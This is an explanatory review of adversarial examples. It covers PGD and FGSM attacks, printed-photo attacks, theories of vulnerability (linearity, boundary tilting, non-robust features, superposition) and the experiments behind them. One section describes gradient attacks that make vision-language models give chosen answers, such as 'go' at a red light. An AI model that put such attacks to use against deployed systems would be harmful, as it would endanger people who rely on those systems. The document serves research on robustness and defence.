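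"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports an experiment on five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. PGD was run on each image from 100,000 random points in the box around it until the loss stopped rising. The loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps, and the final values for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This held for both standard and PGD-trained networks, though the final losses were much lower on the PGD-trained ones.

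The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as one would expect for random points in the box, and the perturbations were almost at right angles to each other. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two maxima but stayed far above its value at a random point. Some perturbations even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, the opposite of what one would choose using FGSM's approximation. It seems that high-loss points are spread throughout the box and that an attacker does not need to find any particular one.

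Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attack that uses only gradients of the loss will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that an attack uses only first derivatives. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, in which a system must withstand every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power, but not every conceivable attacker. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD also resists all other first-order attacks.

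The evidence for the conjecture is suggestive but narrow. Although a hundred thousand starts is a lot for one image, they sample very little of a box with 3,072 dimensions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist, since they had found only that gradient steps did not lead to such points. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that don't use gradients, and one of these beat PGD on their MNIST network under an ℓ2 budget.

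Later comparisons support a weaker claim, that the strongest gradient attacks include careful versions of PGD. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which draws on the AttackBench results for nine networks, names four attacks that consistently did better than the rest. One is APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. The same study found APGD optimal or nearly so in one code library and drastically worse in another, so a claim that a model is robust to PGD depends heavily on which implementation was used. The rankings don't directly test the conjecture, because they are based on how small a perturbation each attack needs, not on how high a loss it reaches within a fixed budget.

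### Through a printer and a camera

An attack that is stronger on the digital file can be weaker once the image is printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor lighting, cropped the pictures automatically, and classified them with Inception v3. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive this process. For each attack, they measured how often the photograph undid it. They counted an attack as undone if the network classified the clean file correctly and the altered file incorrectly, but classified the photograph of the altered picture correctly.

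| Attack, budget of 16 levels | Accuracy on photos of altered images | Undone by the photo, random images | Undone by the photo, confident errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks. The attack aimed at the least likely label had fooled the classifier on almost every digital file but became the weakest on the photographs, while FGSM lost almost none of its effect. FGSM's perturbations were also the most likely to survive at the smaller budgets of 2, 4 and 8 levels, although at a budget of 2 the camera still undid 61.1% of them. Each figure comes from at most 102 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the order was the same at every budget.

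Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values that printing and photography disturb. The last column fits this explanation. It covers only images on which the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer, and the iterative attacks survived less often on these than on random images. Extra steps apparently increased the network's confidence but made the attacks more fragile. The explanation also fits the digital tests, in which changes in brightness and contrast undid few of the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

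### The same loop on a vision-language model

PGD does not require a fixed list of categories. A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so an attacker with the weights can backpropagate from those logits to the pixels, just as with a classifier.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an openly available model. Given a picture of a red traffic light and the prompt "should I stop or go?", the model answers "stop". The attack uses PGD to increase the logit margin, the logit for "go" minus the logit for "stop", without changing the prompt. After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1. After twenty, it led by 13.7 to 5.6, and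 the model answered "go". The same procedure also produced the answer "eject", which the designer of a traffic-light system might not think to guard against.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using 50 iterative steps and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. They computed gradients only through the vision encoder, which converts the picture into numbers for the language model, and pushed its output away from the original. A separate language model judged that the new descriptions no longer matched the original ones in at least 93% of cases for every model. Attacks meant to make a model describe a different, randomly chosen picture succeeded much less often, in 2% to 41% of cases.

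Longer answers also weaken the link between the loss and what the model writes. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model, describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." They used PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and a budget of 16 levels. The model mentioned a coconut when describing 38 of the photographs. For another nine, the attack brought the loss on the target caption below its first-stage success threshold, but the descriptions contained no coconut. The usual loss for a caption scores each token as if the model had already written the ones before it, so a model writing freely may never begin the target caption.

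## Why the gradient that trains a model also breaks it

FGSM and PGD work on so many classifiers because adding one multiplication to the calculation that trains a network produces the gradient an attacker needs.

### Two gradients from one backward pass

The first layer of a network turns the image x into a list of numbers z = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The later layers receive only z. Backpropagation works back from the loss to z and produces an error signal g, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of z changes. From g, one multiplication gives either gradient:

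weight gradient = g xᵀ

input gradient = Wᵀ g

Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ between pixel j and entry i of z changes that entry in proportion to the pixel's value xⱼ, so the loss changes at the rate gᵢxⱼ. Raising pixel j changes each entry i of z in proportion to Wᵢⱼ, so the loss changes at a rate equal to the sum of Wᵢⱼgᵢ over all i.

In the four-pixel example of logistic regression, z is the score and g is the probability of the true class minus one, or −0.426.

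| Pixel | Value | Weight | Weight gradient (g × value) | Input gradient (g × weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.21 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.17 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −3 | −0.09 | +1.28 |

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Subtracting a tenth of the weight gradient raises the probability of the true class from 57.4% to 58.3%. An attack instead changes the pixels so that the loss increases, and the FGSM step with ε = 0.1 cuts the same probability to 41%.

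Ordinary training never uses the input gradient, but backpropagation can compute it by going one step further back from the first hidden layer (*Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, 2015). In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues computed the weight and input gradients in the same backward pass. They subtracted a multiple of the weight gradient from the weights and added ε times the sign of the input gradient to the perturbation. Training a CIFAR-10 network this way took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training with the same number of updates. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a related method that saves more computation by reusing g for several updates of the image.

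### What ordinary training leaves open

Training lowers the average loss at the training images, and that average does not include the slope of the loss around them. Two classifiers that give the same probabilities on every training image therefore have the same training loss, even if the loss is nearly flat around each image for one and steep for the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that a large enough network with a hidden layer could represent a function that stays almost constant near each training image. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained for comparison classified 95.01% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.00% after 20 steps of PGD.

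One of the gaps occurs at pixels that are blank in every training image, such as the corner pixels of MNIST digits. Their values in x are zero, so the entries of g xᵀ for their weights are zero too. Those weights keep their random starting values unless a separate rule shrinks them. The input gradient Wᵀg still depends on them, so an attacker can raise the loss by adding faint ink at those pixels.

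An image that the model classifies correctly with high confidence can still be vulnerable. In logistic regression, the input gradient is about 400 times smaller when the true label has a probability of 99.9% than when it has a probability of 57%. But FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the signs are the same in both cases, so it takes the same step and lowers the true label's logit by the same amount. The more confidently classified image is harder to flip only because its logit starts higher.

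Small gradients at the training images don't guarantee small gradients elsewhere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, the average input gradient shrank on training images but grew on test images. After about 40 passes through the training data, the test error was still falling while the cross-entropy on the test set rose. The last few points of accuracy came with much larger gradients, and stopping training early left the networks less vulnerable.

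### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as Szegedy and colleagues had suspected. Designers favour units that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but a linear function of many inputs can change a great deal when every input changes slightly.

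Take a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, with weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative. A change of 8/255 to one value shifts the score by 0.05 × 0.031, or about 0.0016. If the attacker chooses the direction of every change to match the sign of its weight, the shifts add up:

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

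√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

The aligned change shifts the score about 55 times as far as random noise does, although both change every value by 8 levels. If the picture's original score is 2, the right class has a probability of 88%. Random noise barely changes that, but the aligned change lowers the score to −2.8, which gives the wrong class a probability of 94%.

The same shift flips the label of a picture that the classifier got right with 99% confidence, by lowering its score from 4.6 to −0.2. The loss rises by 0.80, although the input gradient implies a rise of only 0.05. Training can also raise confidence without making a picture harder to attack. Doubling all the weights (and any constant) turns the score of 2 into 4 and the probability of 88% into 98%, but it also doubles the attacker's shift, so the classifier becomes more than 99% confident in the wrong answer after the attack.

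Several experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* fit this account. Random changes mostly cancel, so training on them should give little protection. A maxout network trained on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for one trained without the noise. Another experiment used a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that gives a class a high score only near a stored centre. FGSM caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for the shallow softmax classifier.

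The account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation only has to point roughly along a model's gradient, and models trained on the same task may learn similar weights. When the maxout network and the shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and radial basis function networks, the figure was 54.3%. This is still far above what independent errors would produce, so similar linear weights are probably not the whole reason.

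### Whether more pixels make a network more vulnerable

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that weights get smaller as the number of inputs, n, grows. Designers scale a network's initial random weights in proportion to 1/√n so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The aligned shift therefore grows with √n, not with n as in the calculation above, which kept the weights the same size. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the inputs by 49 and divides the typical weight by 7, so an aligned change of 8 levels shifts the score by about 34 instead of 4.8. The typical effect of a random change stays at 0.09.

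They proved that the input gradient grows in this way for many kinds of network at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers. Since training changes the weights, they also tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights on each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but the gradient's ℓ1 norm grew with √n and the networks became easier to attack. The enlarged pictures contain no new information, which suggests that the classifiers are at fault, not the images. Strong adversarial training removed the growth but began to reduce accuracy.

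The budget in that experiment was 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one level. The experiments in which the linear term accounted for most of the damage used 0.5%, or just over one level. These results are good evidence about very small perturbations, but weaker evidence about the usual budget of 8 levels.

Copying pixels is an artificial way to enlarge a picture. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank detailed photographs and AI-generated pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. They measured the smallest mean squared change per pixel value that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell as image size increased, by a factor of about 6 on food photographs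 and more than 20 on identifying which image generator had made a picture.

If the networks' scores stayed the same size, the √n rule would predict a 39-fold fall. Among the undefended networks on those two tasks, the actual factor ranged from about 7 to over 130. The rule evidently predicts the direction of the change correctly but its size poorly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

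### The boundary-tilting objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the linear argument includes the growth of the attacker's shift but leaves out the growth of the score. If a picture has more pixels and the weights keep the same pattern, both grow in proportion, so the attacker gains nothing. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine to separate 3s from 7s. The ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel stayed at about 0.16.

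The objection shows that the 3,072-input example assumes the pixels' contributions to the score nearly cancel. If the pixel values average 0.5, the absolute contributions add up to about 77, so a score of 2 means that nearly all of them cancel. A picture whose contributions mostly had the same sign might score 40, and a shift of 4.8 would not matter. The degree of cancellation probably also explains why enlarging the pictures had such different effects in the two studies. The support vector machine's weights look like an average image of a 3 minus an average image of a 7, so the contributions from a digit's own pixels share a sign almost as consistently as those from the attacker's changes. In a network with random weights, an ordinary picture's contributions largely cancel, while the attacker's do not.

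Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The smallest change that reaches its decision boundary turns the right half grey, and a person could not name the class of that picture either. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

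Their own explanation is that a boundary can lie close to the data if it tilts along directions in which the data barely vary. Suppose the first of two measurements is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second is irrelevant and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses only the first measurement has its boundary a distance of 1 from each class. Adding 100 times the second measurement to the score typically changes it by 0.1, so the classifier is still right practically every time. But its boundary is now only about 0.01 from a typical point, because changing the second measurement by 0.01 changes the score by 1, enough to cancel the first.

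Regularization, a penalty on large weights during training, controls this tilt in a linear support vector machine. Tanay and Griffin measured the angle between the weights and the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. The angle grew from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularization to about 83 degrees with the weakest. The error rate on test digits was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weak regularization, the machine overfitted the training digits, and the perturbations that fooled it became fainter and looked like random noise, much like the panda perturbation computed for GoogLeNet.

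They inferred from this resemblance that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks, but did not test this on one. Their remedy could fail even in the linear case. When they rescaled each pixel before training, the most accurate regularized classifier had a test error of 1.2%, but its angle was about 86 degrees. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

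### Where the straight line fails

Boundary tilting does not require curvature, so it can be combined with the linear explanation. Linearity lets small changes add up, and the tilt helps determine how many are needed. Neither explanation accounts for the advantage of PGD over FGSM. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise this as a difficulty for the linear account and report that researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

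On the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the standard way, FGSM lowered accuracy by about two-thirds as much as PGD did when both could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The rest of PGD's effect depended on recomputing the gradient as the image changed.

The directions of the perturbations are further evidence of curvature. If the loss were linear throughout the allowed box, the PGD perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient would have lowered the loss instead of raising it. Mądry and colleagues also observed that perturbations correlated less with the original gradient as they grew.

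*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) suggests how far a linear approximation holds. The method computes adversarial examples from a linearized version of a trained network, without input gradients. On MNIST, networks trained with it were as robust as those trained with 40 steps of PGD for ℓ2 budgets up to 1.2% of the image's size, but less robust at larger budgets. This agrees with the summary of earlier experiments in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which describes deep networks as only locally linear.

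Linearity also does not explain why training produces large weights in some directions and not others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) accepts that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but attributes the sensitive directions to how networks pack many features into fewer dimensions.

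## Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the directions to which a network is most sensitive carry real information about the label. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label even in pictures the network was not trained on. Ordinary training leads a network to use any pattern that helps it predict the label, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can then change the network's answer by reversing a faint pattern, while the picture looks the same to people.

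### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. It is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

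Suppose one measurement of a picture is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Scaled to +1 or −1, its usefulness is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.1 shifts the scaled feature by 0.2, which cuts its usefulness to 0.6. A fainter measurement is always +0.02 or −0.02 and matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.9. The same shift of 0.1 moves this scaled feature by 5, which cuts its usefulness to −4.1. Ordinary training includes no attacker, so it favours the fainter measurement.

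Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case exactly, with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves centred on μ and −μ. The best classifier weights each measurement by μ/σ², where σ² is the variance. For small ℓ2 budgets, adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current model) gives the same weights as ordinary training would if every variance were larger:

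σ²(robust) = σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

λ falls as the budget grows. A strong measurement might have μ = 1 and σ² = 1, and a faint one μ = 0.02 and σ² = 0.0001. Used alone, the strong one gives the right answer 84% of the time and the faint one 98%. Their ordinary weights are 1 and 200, so an attacker who shifts the faint measurement by 0.1 changes the score by 20. With λ = 20, the weights become 0.91 and 0.38, and the same shift changes the score by only 0.04. The classifier is now much harder to attack because it relies far less on the faint measurement, even though that measurement is the more accurate of the two.

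### Filtering the training pictures

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the proposal on real photographs. In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then train a network on the result in the ordinary way. They could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training picture. They started from another picture, chosen at random, and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the values in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those for the original. They gave the rebuilt picture the original's label. It should contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses, while any other features come from the random starting picture and are unrelated to the label.

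As a control, they rebuilt the pictures in the same way from an ordinary network's hidden layer. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training pictures | Training method | Unaltered | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
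| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps did not reduce this figure much further. The new network was still far less robust than the network used to make its training images. It did better on rebuilt test images (62.5%) than on normal ones, so part of the shortfall comes from the difference between the two.

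### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment does the reverse, and leaves only non-robust features to connect the pictures with the right labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training picture a target label. In the random-label set, the target is any of the ten classes. In the fixed-label set, it is the next class on the list, so every dog becomes a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
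3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network give the target label.
4. Save the altered picture with the target label.
5. Train a new network on the saved pictures in the ordinary way.
6. Test it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

Nearly every picture in the new training set looks mislabeled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect".

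| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-label result is more striking. A network that learned what a person would learn from those pictures would call test dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong, while random guessing would get 10% right. The new network got 43.7% right and gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. Only the perturbation linked the training pictures labelled "frog" to real frogs, so PGD must have added patterns that real frogs also have.

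When Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-label set with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's output, so these pictures contained few non-robust patterns for the target class, and the new network learned the shifted labels, such as "frog" for pictures of dogs.

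### The replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test and criticize the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each reproduced the mislabelled-picture experiment. The replies therefore mostly discuss what the result means.

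The perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features. In the random-label set, visible features start out unrelated to the labels, so a network could learn from even a slight push towards the target class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on that set using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% on normal test pictures. Robust features could therefore account for a good part of the 63.3%. On the fixed-label set the same classifier got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain the network's result on that set.

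In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh also shows a flaw in the definition. Blending a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust, although everything informative in it is robust. The fixed-label experiment rules out this trivial case, because PGD would have flipped only the useless part, and the new network would have learned the wrong label from the useful part.

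In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace argued that the perturbations were not needed. Wallace briefly trained a network to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy. Wallace concluded that both experiments are forms of distillation, in which a new network learns from an old network's outputs, including its mistakes. For example, if the old network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the new network can still learn from that mistake that frogs often appear against green.

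In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that their proposal was exactly that perturbations pass on useful features. They argued that a new network could not learn to classify normal pictures from perturbations that contained nothing useful. This seems right, but it depends on showing that some perturbations contain nothing useful and that a network learns nothing from them.

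Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found such perturbations with a modified PGD attack. Its steps lower the attacked network's loss for the target label and also the average loss of ten other networks for the true label. This cancels most patterns that would push every network towards the target and leaves those specific to the attacked network. The attack still succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. Nakkiran then built fixed-label training sets with this attack and with ordinary PGD.

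| Attack | Success on a new network | Accuracy after training, correct labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible, wrong labels and almost nothing else. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without containing useful features, although ordinary PGD does not usually find such examples. The PGD row for the max norm also weakens a claim in the response by Engstrom and colleagues. They pointed out that their own fixed-label network had learned the hidden patterns better than the visible ones, but Nakkiran's network did the opposite under the usual max-norm budget.

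Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the cause was overfitting.

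Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. Their claim was that removing faults such as overfitting will not eliminate adversarial examples, because accurate classifiers will still rely on fragile patterns that predict the label. The experiments support this narrower claim well, but they do not show what share of the vulnerability comes from such patterns.

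### Why attacks transfer

Shared patterns would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile pattern from the same kind of data, reversing that pattern in an image should push both towards the same wrong label.

The agreement figures in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* are consistent with models relying on such patterns. When a shallow softmax classifier and a maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would match 11% of the time. Across all the examples that fooled the maxout network, including those the other model got right, the figures were 54.6% for the softmax classifier and 16.0% for the radial basis function network.

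Averaging several networks gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds. The combined model misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples made for all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made for just one. Adversarial training did reduce transfer. An adversarially trained maxout network misclassified only 19.6% of examples made for an ordinary one, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of examples made for the adversarially trained one.

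Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by supposing that all these models resemble the same linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the models resemble each other because they found the same predictive patterns in the data. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-label set built with a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. The designs that learned most from the ResNet-50's adversarial examples were also the ones those examples fooled most often after normal training. Engstrom and colleagues plotted Nakkiran's examples alongside these results, and the examples fell on the same trend line, with almost no transfer and almost no learning. Five designs are a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce both effects, but Nakkiran's result makes the link more convincing.

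### More features than dimensions

Another explanation starts from how a network stores features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, which are the separate numbers in a layer. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. At most 20 directions in a 20-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another, so a layer that stores 100 features there must let some directions overlap.

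This can work well when most features are absent from most pictures. A layer can even store two features in a single number, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. If the two rarely occur together, the next layer can recover either one by setting values of the wrong sign to zero.

The drawback is interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose fifty other features each overlap with "frog" by 0.1. If an ordinary picture contains two of them at a strength of 1, they add 0.2 to the frog reading, which a threshold of 0.3 removes. But an attacker who raises all fifty by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which exceeds the threshold, so the network detects a frog. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

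Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to recover them. These models do not classify anything, so damage from an attack means error in recovering the features. The models pack in more features when the features are rarer, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 models, more superposition generally meant more damage from a one-step attack, although vulnerability dipped where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

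The evidence is less direct for real networks, because nobody knows the full list of their features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's values by activating a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests that those classifiers had less superposition. In the last stage of an 18-layer classifier, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. The PGD increase would be expected if the attack works through many small interferences between features, but it could also mean that PGD produces unusual values that the autoencoder represents poorly. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real classifier and see whether its robustness changed.

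*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version of the 2025 interference paper mentioned earlier, uses a task in which each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so it can always be computed. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. PGD's perturbations closely matched those the researchers derived from the layout of the features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). However, the researchers' formula is the gradient of the logit margin, so PGD should match it in any linear network, with or without superposition.

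A control experiment provides stronger evidence. When the layer had as many numbers as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attack attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's prediction also altered the correct label.

In the same task, when the pieces of evidence occurred independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Transfer rose to 33% when evidence for paired classes tended to appear together. Correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. Correlations in the data can therefore cause transfer by making networks arrange their features in the same way.

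Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. If the directions for different classes overlap in that layer, an attack that makes the classifier label a truck as a car should also change the logits of other classes by predictable amounts. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two numbers for CIFAR-10's ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have far more than ten numbers in that layer and are still easy to attack, so overlap between the classes is probably not the main reason they are vulnerable. It may matter more in networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights. Increasing that penalty reduced the number of dimensions a classifier effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition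 is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Where the two accounts meet and where they differ

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts by suggesting that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. In a small model like Gorton and Lewis's, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and 70 by 0.2 to make them faint. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

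The match is exact, but the design made it likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 at the rarest setting, while a faint feature never exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could overwhelm any faint feature. The model also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means only "faint", not "useful for classification but fragile". The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real classifier.

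Both accounts treat vulnerability as a side effect of learning useful features, and both imply that a network must give something up to become robust. They disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the data and the attacker's budget determine this, so a faint pattern is fragile in any network that uses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on the network. The same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in one where it interferes with them.

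The existing experiments do not settle whether attacks work by changing fragile patterns that predict the label or by exploiting interference between features stored in superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain the mislabelled-picture result, because an attack through interference activates features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this. Training on filtered pictures made a network more robust, but this may be because the filtering removed fragile patterns or because it left fewer features to store. Nakkiran's black and white squares do not fit either explanation easily, since the pictures contain only one useful feature, which is robust.

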